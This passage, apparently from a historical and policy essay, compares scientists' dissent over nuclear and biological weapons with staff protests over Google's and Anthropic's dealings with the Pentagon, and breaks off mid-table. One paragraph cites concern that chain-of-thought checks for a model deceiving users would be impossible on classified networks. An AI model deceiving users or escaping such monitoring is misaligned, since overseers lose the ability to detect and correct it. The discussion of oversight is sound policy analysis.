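That July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels also polled the Chicago scientists. Section chiefs showed the questions to some people in their groups, and each voter put the number of their chosen option in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

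| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
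| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

*Unexpected Opposition* says that somebody at the time added the first three options together, which gives 87% in favour of some military use. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says the same poll showed over 80% in favour of a demonstration, which is the sum of the second, third and fourth options. Both sums are correct because most voters accepted eventual military use but wanted a demonstration first.

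The most popular option is the hardest to interpret because, as Kirstein notes, people at the time used "military demonstration" for anything from a limited strike on a military target to the bombing of a city. Some of the 69 who chose it may have voted for something close to what happened at Hiroshima, except that the option also promised a new chance to surrender. It is safer to say that only 23 of the 150 chose immediate use on purely military grounds.

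The dissent did not last in this form. The American Physical Society notes that, with some exceptions, atomic scientists at first supported the bombings.

### What happened to the signers

On 4 July, the day Szilard wrote his covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, asking for an account of Cherwell's wartime meeting with Szilard. Gene Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, which published Groves's letter, explains that Groves could have prosecuted Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned secrets at that meeting, but Groves found nothing he could use.

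Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer of the petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Dannen infers that the lists were a tool for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. According to the museum's history of the petition, few signers went on working on weapons, but some could not get security clearance and others did not want to do the work, so we can't tell from their later careers whether officials retaliated.

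After the bombings, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret. An officer explained that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

### The man who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission led by James Chadwick, his head of department at Liverpool. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one, according to an extract from his 1985 essay in Miller (2005).

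In March 1944, Groves remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that this shocked him, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands fighting Germany. But he stayed on the project for another nine months. According to Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, he later explained that he was unhappy but could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut to the bomb.

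Late in 1944, Chadwick told Rotblat that Germany had no serious bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The security service accused him in a file of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He could show that agents had invented conversations, though he had broken a rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe. The head of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

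The security service barred Joseph Rotblat from telling colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, so a departure that might have been a protest went unexplained. Colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that one of them had acted on them. The ban also weakens the frequent claim that he was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds. He may well have been, but since he had to hide his motive, other scientists who left may have hidden theirs.

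Rotblat wondered why others for whom Germany had been the main reason did not leave too. From conversations before and after he left, he gave these explanations:

- Most often, they were curious to see whether the theory would work, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to work against its further use once peace came.
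- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

He thought that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Scientists who gave either of the first two explanations were putting off the moral question until the bomb existed. Those two explanations also fit engaged followership, which emphasises a shared goal, better than they fit simple fear. But these explanations are one man's recollection of what his colleagues told him, and few people readily admit that they stayed for the sake of their career.

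Brown (2025), Rotblat's biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Rotblat's departure was "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat published 40 years later, "but no less noble". Rotblat's wife was missing in occupied Poland, and a physics department in Liverpool wanted him back. Both facts made leaving easier, though neither shows that his stated reason was false. He later moved into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences on arms control and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

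Some physicists had avoided the problem by never joining the project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, mentions Max Born and Lise Meitner, who refused to have anything to do with it. Scientists who refuse at that stage don't need permission to leave. Many American academics did something similar in the 1980s when they pledged to take no missile-defence money.

### Refusal and return in Iraq

Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, was a senior adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission when Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. By his own account, he objected to Saddam's repression and to turning civilian nuclear research towards weapons. Security officers arrested him that December and tortured him. He says that Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half-brother and intelligence chief, later visited him in custody and asked him to help build a bomb, and that he refused. He spent about eleven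 years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement, and escaped during the 1991 Gulf War.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had studied in Britain and worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, was one of the commission's most senior scientists. He appealed to Saddam on Shahristani's behalf, and the regime detained him too, for about 20 months. After his release in September 1981 he led Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until the Gulf War.

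Accounts conflict about both men. Some attribute Shahristani's arrest to suspected links with the Dawa Party, a Shia opposition movement, rather than to any refusal to build weapons. Jafar maintains that Iraq had no weapons programme until after June 1981, when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists and studied captured records for *Unclear Physics* (2016), also dates the sustained effort to after the raid. This timing makes it less likely that Shahristani was arrested for refusing to join a programme already under way. But it does not contradict his story about Barzan, who could have wanted a bomb before Iraq had an organisation to build one.

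Accounts of Jafar's motives differ. Some say that his captors made him watch the torture of other prisoners until he agreed to cooperate. Jafar himself gives more weight to the Israeli attack, which seemed to show that a civilian programme under international inspection could not protect Iraq. Both may have influenced him. After 20 months in detention, he could have sincerely believed that Iraq needed a deterrent, but nobody can tell what he would have decided if he had been free to refuse.

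Saddam coerced Jafar into returning to work but still knew little about what his scientists were doing. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the regime monitored them poorly and that the programme's leaders could hide slow progress for years. This was an extreme principal-agent problem, since Saddam could punish failure but could not easily recognise it. Slow progress is not evidence of sabotage, however, because the work was difficult and Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the 1980s.

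### Biopreparat and the American programme that did not exist

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, ran much of it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe layers of cover stories. Outsiders heard that the institutes made medicines and vaccines. Some employees heard that the secret work was for defence, and only those with higher clearance learned that it was for weapons.

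Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. According to accounts based on his British debriefing, he had accepted the post for its generous research money and had grown distressed about what the research was for. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a business trip to France. Few Soviet scientists in his position could travel abroad, and he could not have left openly.

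Pasechnik revealed a much larger effort than Western governments had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites. Their hosts included Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman, he admits helping to hide the truth from them.

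Alibek writes that he believed for years that the United States was also breaking the treaty. An officer had told him so when he began the work, and the idea made the programme seem like a patriotic duty. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviets had some reason to think it continued. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information suggesting that it did.

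In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites and found no sign of an active programme. He says his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans of cheating. He resigned in early 1992 and left for the United States with his family later that year.

What Alibek saw in America could plausibly have changed his mind, but he had other reasons too. The Soviet Union dissolved within weeks of his visit, and he was a Kazakh officer losing both his state and his career. The rest of the delegation saw the same empty buildings, and none of them is known to have defected.

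### Fear, secrecy and a way out

| Case | Feared rival | Threat | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists | Germany, until its defeat | Prosecution for disclosure, loss of clearance | Other scientific work, under an oath of secrecy |
| Rotblat | Germany, until late 1944 | Arrest if he gave his reason | A post in Liverpool |
| Shahristani and Jafar | Israel, especially after June 1981 | Prison and torture | Almost none |
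| Pasechnik and Alibek | The United States | Prison or worse for treason | Travel abroad, then the Soviet collapse |

A rival's programme is an effective justification for dangerous work because the scientists can't inspect it. They rely on the sponsor, who wants the weapon, for the facts, as AI researchers might if a government told their company that a hostile state was ahead. Rotblat and Alibek left when they learned that the rival programme did not exist. But most of their colleagues stayed after learning the same thing, or after Germany's surrender meant that it no longer mattered. According to a record by Groves that Byers quotes, Groves and the under-secretary of war agreed in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue. By then the project had other purposes, and the scientists had other reasons to finish it.

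Compartmentalising information, so that each person learns only what the job requires, reduces dissent in two ways. Someone who knows only one part of a project may not realise what it is for, and many Manhattan Project workers could not have signed Szilard's petition because they did not know they were making a bomb. Secrecy also stops people who do know from finding each other. But Pasechnik and Alibek were senior enough to see most of the Soviet biological weapons programme and still worked in it for years, so knowing the purpose of the work was not enough to make them refuse it.

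Jafar returned to work under severe coercion, so his compliance reveals little about his judgement, whereas a Chicago physicist who stayed after May 1945 was choosing more freely. Yet Shahristani, who faced the worst punishment, was the one who refused outright, so simply comparing what people stood to lose can't predict what an individual will do. Rotblat, Pasechnik and Alibek all complied until they had somewhere to go, then left. Having somewhere to go seems to have mattered most for people who already had doubts.

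The cases also differ in whether dissent changed anything. Szilard petitioned the government that had made the decision, and it filed the petition away. Pasechnik told a rival government, which had both a reason to act and the power to pressure Moscow. Defection is not generally the better course, though, because a defector can also give a rival the means to build the same weapon.

Memoirs are a poor basis for estimating how often scientists behave in these ways. Shahristani became a leading politician after Saddam's fall, and Jafar has a reputation to defend. David Willman reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2007 that Alibek and organisations connected with him had received about $28 million in federal grants and contracts while he was warning Americans about biological attack. Leitenberg and Zilinskas confirm much of his account of Biopreparat, but specialists have questioned some of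 his more alarming claims.

A scientist who defects can be a less reliable witness than one who stays. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who fled in 1994, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. Jafar, who had stayed and run the nuclear weapons programme, told American interrogators in 2003 that it had ended in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Jafar was right.

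Defectors are also over-represented because they write books and governments want to hear from them. Alibek put Biopreparat's workforce at about 30,000, but histories of dissent there usually concern two people. The thousands who stayed may have been enthusiastic, afraid, ignorant of the purpose or privately appalled, and almost nobody asked them. Daniels's poll is valuable because he asked people in writing while they were still at work and before they knew how the war would end.

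## What happened between DeepMind and Google?

The founders of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory, tried to set limits on their technology before handing it over, whereas the Chicago scientists objected to an unannounced atomic attack when the Army already controlled the bomb. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, that a written agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how anyone could have enforced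 it.

### Project Mario and the search for independence

The ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk took part as an outsider. Four months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google's AI work, and the board never met again. Independent overseers were hard to find because the people who knew enough to challenge Google often wanted to build AI themselves.

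DeepMind's founders then tried to loosen Google's ownership, an effort they called Project Mario. Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind for which he interviewed Hassabis. The founders proposed a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents. A majority needs five votes, so Alphabet would still have been paying for the laboratory but could no longer have overruled DeepMind without winning over at least two of the independents.

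Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused to let DeepMind move under a semi-independent board, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a safety researcher who resigned that year. The founders also considered other legal forms. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes a "global interest company", meant to serve the world as well as its owner. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which carries part of a Wall Street Journal report, mentions a structure like those nonprofit groups use. The founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over.

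| Design | Who would have had the last word | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board promised in 2014 | The board, at least over AGI | Met once, in August 2015 |
| Project Mario's board of nine | Whichever side won over two independents | Pichai refused a semi-independent board |
| Nonprofit-style company | A body outside Google's sole control | Talks ended by April 2021 |
| Ethics board announced in 2021 | Senior Google executives, who held most of the seats | Google kept control |

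The founders were in a weak position to bargain. If the talks failed, Alphabet would still own DeepMind, and the founders could resign but could not take the computers, the patents or several hundred colleagues' contracts with them. They also needed Alphabet's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the same year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A sponsor that covers losses on that scale has little reason to give up control, particularly of a technology it expects to become the core of its business.

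### Hassabis's case for working from within

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted "trustless" safeguards, meaning they would work even if Google's leaders proved unreliable. He came to think this was unrealistic. In passages that Turner quotes, Hassabis says that a board of overseers would be likely to fail "when it came to the crunch", and that anyone who writes firm rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided to try "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He reasoned that if he and Google's executives succeeded together, they would come to trust him and would include him in discussions when a safety question came up.

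Turner thinks this is backwards. A person at the table faces the same hard decisions as a board would, but with less transparency, and their shares, friendships and self-image all depend on the company. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Google had refused the alternative. That looks like a rationalisation, but Hassabis could equally have learned from the original board, which had collapsed after one meeting.

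This kind of influence is also very hard to check. If Hassabis talked Pichai out of a dangerous project, few people would hear of it. If he argued and lost, outsiders would see the same contract as if he had said nothing.

*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes DeepMind's April 2023 merger with Google Brain as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which now built the Gemini models that Google puts into its products. He gained staff and computers, and became more important to Pichai. But the merger made any future separation much harder, because DeepMind's researchers were now working alongside Google's on models that Google could not do without.

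### Google drops its ban on weapons work

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In them, it ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That year, DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who later became its chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

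Some staff thought Google was already breaking its promise. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of DeepMind's workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that they also asked for a new governance body, and that Google took no decisive action. One of their concerns was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and AI services to Israel.

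On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. An interviewer later asked him whether he had compromised on the promise of 2014. He replied that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He added that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

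Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and also changed nothing. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 document did include a test of benefits against risks. But it also included flat bans that applied whatever the result of that test, and Google deleted those bans. Google had replaced red lines with case-by-case judgements by its own executives. Turner objects that a principle is useful only if it stops people from talking themselves into something when the benefits look large.

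Google may still have been willing to refuse some military work after the change. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew on 11 February, after its proposal was among those selected. Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review before the withdrawal, although Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". So the review could still stop a project whose purpose was obvious, but it is much less useful when the customer does not have to tell Google the purpose.

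### The campaign inside Google

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Google was DeepMind's sponsor, but the government was a large customer that could punish Google in turn. In late February, for example, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for keeping limits on the use of its models.

After federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis in January, Alex Turner began campaigning for Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and none of them replied. When the news about Anthropic broke, he turned to the Pentagon talks and posted a call to support Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then privately approached those colleagues about a petition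 to Dean. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two.

Turner thought Pichai might worry about losing a few people who were very hard to replace, or even Dean alone, but not about 100 engineers resigning. He expected a larger group to be easier to break up, because Google could offer some members retention bonuses and the rest would lose heart. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a plan needs five people to hold firm and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, all five will hold firm only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But a plan that depends on one person fails if that person decides against it.

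Dean did act publicly in March, when he and other Google researchers signed a brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures added to some officials' worries that Google might later back out of a deal, as it had over Maven. At lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean also head a review body for military contracts, but Dean did not take this up.

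Turner had written a 25-page proposal for this body. It would have had seven senior members, two of them from Google Cloud, and would have advised on contracts under two standards, which required appropriate human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, and Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the company's AI staff would have learned in a yearly report when that happened. This was much less than Project Mario had asked for, since it left every decision with Google and only made the body's advice more awkward to ignore.

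On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. When he pressed the senior staff for a decision, they did not reply. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. Whatever the reason, nobody had to reject his proposal, and the same was true of Szilard's petition.

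Senior managers had meanwhile been telling him not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign a deal for all lawful uses. The managers may well have believed this, but their assurances would have discouraged protest either way, since people have little reason to risk their careers to prevent something their managers say will not happen.

In late April employees asked Pichai in an open letter "to refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads", according to Daily Sabah. Published counts of the signatures range from 560 to more than 600, probably because people were still signing when the first reports appeared. The signatories came from across Google, not only DeepMind. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The request was almost certainly too late by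 then. News that Google had signed came out at about the same time as the letter, and Turner heard it from a Signal group at 11.45 p.m.

### What Google agreed to

The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". In the reported text, both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and target selection, without proper human oversight and control. However, Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

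Google says these terms restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its management told staff that giving the government access to commercial models, under industry-standard terms, was a responsible way to support national security. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. There is also a serious argument that a company should not be able to veto lawful military operations, because in a democracy those decisions belong to elected governments.

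Critics mainly object that "should not" expresses a wish and does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Turner considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's. Even a binding limit would be hard to enforce if Google could not see how the military used the models. This lack of visibility also undermines Hassabis's test for new projects, since nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of uses they don't know about. In principal-agent terms, Google cannot observe its customer's actions and has given up the right to respond if it learns of them.

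Turner also has a narrower objection about AI safety. Advanced models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This record of what the model is doing is imperfect, but trained staff can search it for signs that the model is deceiving its users. Turner expects any case Google makes for the safety of a very advanced model to rely heavily on such checks. Google's engineers could not do them on a classified network, because it is cut off from the company's own systems. The military could train its own people to do the checks, and Turner hopes it will, but he thinks that by default nobody will do them.

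His argument depends on a guess about how Google delivers the models, because the technical arrangements are secret. There is also no public evidence that anyone has misused the models. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* cautions that the reporting does not show Google's models independently selecting targets. The dispute is mostly about what Google could do if something went wrong.

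### The union drive and the first departures

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 5 May 2026) reported a campaign by DeepMind's British staff to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Google said that no vote had taken place. The article may refer to a vote among people who had already joined a union, and Google's denial to the formal ballot of a whole workforce that British law sometimes requires before an employer must recognise one.

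Union recognition alone would not have given staff a say over work for the Pentagon. When British authorities force an employer to recognise a union, the union gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can bargain over anything else only if the employer agrees. A union could still make it easier to object, because it can speak for members who don't want to be named and help people with doubts find one another, which the Army's secrecy rules had prevented at Los Alamos.

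Turner resigned in June and published his essay in July. He writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the deal: "When Google signed, I just couldn't do any more work ..." He did not move to a rival, and he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. At that point he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who said that "Management has lost its moral compass".

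Turner's essay is the most detailed inside account of these months, but it comes from one party. He quotes private conversations only with permission, and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them. He infers his harshest judgement, that Dean probably never threatened to resign over the deal, from the lack of binding limits in the contract. The contract could also lack those limits if Dean had made the threat and Pichai had decided to risk losing him.

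### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over Gemini, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice-president, without the title of chief executive (Fortune, 2026).

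One could see this as the end of DeepMind's independence. The founder who spent years negotiating for autonomy now advises the people who build the models, and a Google vice-president runs the laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presents the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Pichai repeatedly stresses the need to accelerate in his message.

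But DeepMind had little formal independence left to lose. Hassabis had also answered to Pichai, and Google had held the decisive powers since at least 2021. He presented the move as his own decision, made so that he could concentrate on how AGI would affect the world, and his successor is a DeepMind veteran. Neither message mentions the Pentagon. Hassabis did give up direct authority over staff and models, which had been one of the main benefits of moving closer to Google. Whether he has more influence as an adviser to Pichai will depend on whether Pichai listens, because Hassabis has no votes or veto.

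Dean left Google at the same time, after 27 years, to start a company with several colleagues. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, though he acknowledges that no public information connects it with the Pentagon deal. The team reportedly wanted the fun and freedom of a new venture. Google became a founding investor in the company and its cloud partner, so Dean still depends on Google.

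### The October resignations

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, resigned in early October. He had already argued in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, that personal trust was a poor substitute for formal controls. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for the company to supply AI safely for military and classified work. Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian retelling of the BBC report, adds that he also considered the oversight inadequate for developing superintelligence safely. He did not claim to know of any particular abuse.

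Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month after three years at DeepMind. She had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. In April she had complained to Bloomberg that Google was asking staff to trust their leaders while leaving everything "very broad". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human", and she told Biddle that she could not help to build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

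She spoke to the BBC despite a clause in her contract restricting her from doing so. "People are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk," she said. Google replied that it had "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and strict policies against retaliation. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google also said it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts that includes checking them against its AI principles.

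These statements can both be true, because employees may be afraid to use a complaints channel even if it is safe. Google had dismissed dozens of people in April 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, saying they had disrupted its offices, and others may have taken this as a broader warning than Google intended. But Turner organised petitions and criticised the company's leaders in an internal channel for months, and he describes no punishment. His experience suggests that staff, at least those with his standing, could object fairly freely inside the company, but that objecting gave them little power.

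### Why most people stayed

| Date | Protest | People | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Letter against military contracts | Nearly 200 at DeepMind | Kept the contracts |
| February 2026 | Petition to Dean | About 250 at DeepMind and Google Research | Signed with the Pentagon two months later |
| April 2026 | Open letter to Pichai | 560 to more than 600 across Google | Signed with the Pentagon |
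| June to October 2026 | Resignations from DeepMind | Turner, Kirsch, Liguori and some unnamed others | Defended its review process |

If nearly 200 people were 5% of DeepMind in 2024, it had about 4,000 employees. Even if everyone who signed the petition to Dean had worked there, they would have been about 6% of that workforce. The three researchers who resigned publicly were fewer than one in a thousand employees. The BBC spoke to several people who had left or were leaving, so the total number of resignations is higher, but the great majority of employees neither signed nor resigned.

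Some of them surely agreed with Hassabis that democracies need AI companies to work with their armed forces. Others may not have seen the agreement as their concern. A researcher who improves Gemini's mathematics is doing the same work as before, for a product that nearly a billion people use, and the military is just one more customer. Google never had to order most of its researchers to do anything they would recognise as military. The directive was the kind of order that Chester Barnard thought people accept without question, though the researchers might have questioned its consequences.

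For those who objected, leaving was expensive and seemed unlikely to help. Google pays its researchers partly in shares, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year. Several other large employers had accepted similar military terms. Those who had joined to make AI safe could also tell themselves that they would do more good by staying, as Hassabis had. Turner replies that the Pentagon deal was the clearest test such people were likely to face, and that their presence had not produced a single binding limit. Given the abandoned drone contest, he may be wrong that their presence achieved nothing, but he is right that it had little effect on the contract.

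Google's ownership mattered most early on, when it allowed Pichai to reject every design for an independent DeepMind. After that, Google rarely needed to use force, because it could rewrite its own principles, decide who reviewed a proposal and how quickly, and choose who ran the laboratory. The staff's greatest leverage was the threat that people Google could not easily replace would leave together. In 2026 they never managed to make that threat openly, and those who resigned left one at a time, after Google had signed.

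## How have AI laboratories answered demands from governments?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a clause the Pentagon wanted, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Google's leaders knew this when they accepted similar terms in April. The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts.

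### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic later built them a separate version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

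These two red lines were only promises by the Pentagon. Anthropic could not alter Claude or switch it off once it was running on military systems. The company also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if someone had broken the rules.

In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email and traded draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

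Amodei had a different objection to each use. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own, a judgement that could change with better models. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to limit them. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could turn millions of those records into profiles of individuals.

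On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats fit together badly, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

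Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers described a far narrower restriction in court, saying that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

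### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Their posts were abusive, but the argument does not depend on the abuse. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and voters can remove the people who apply them, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, officers would have to consult several companies' rules before acting, and those rules might conflict.

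Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical part of this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan properly when a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the remark, as Michael reports it, was an offer to be flexible. But under that arrangement, a commander in an emergency would still have had to wait for a company's approval.

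Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, it was only declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. This argument is good as long as other suppliers exist. It is weaker if a military depends on one model and cannot replace it quickly, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.

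The government's argument shows that it may set its own terms and choose a supplier who accepts them. But most of the litigation was about punishing a supplier who would rather lose the contract than accept those terms, and the argument does not show that the government may do that.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

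| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
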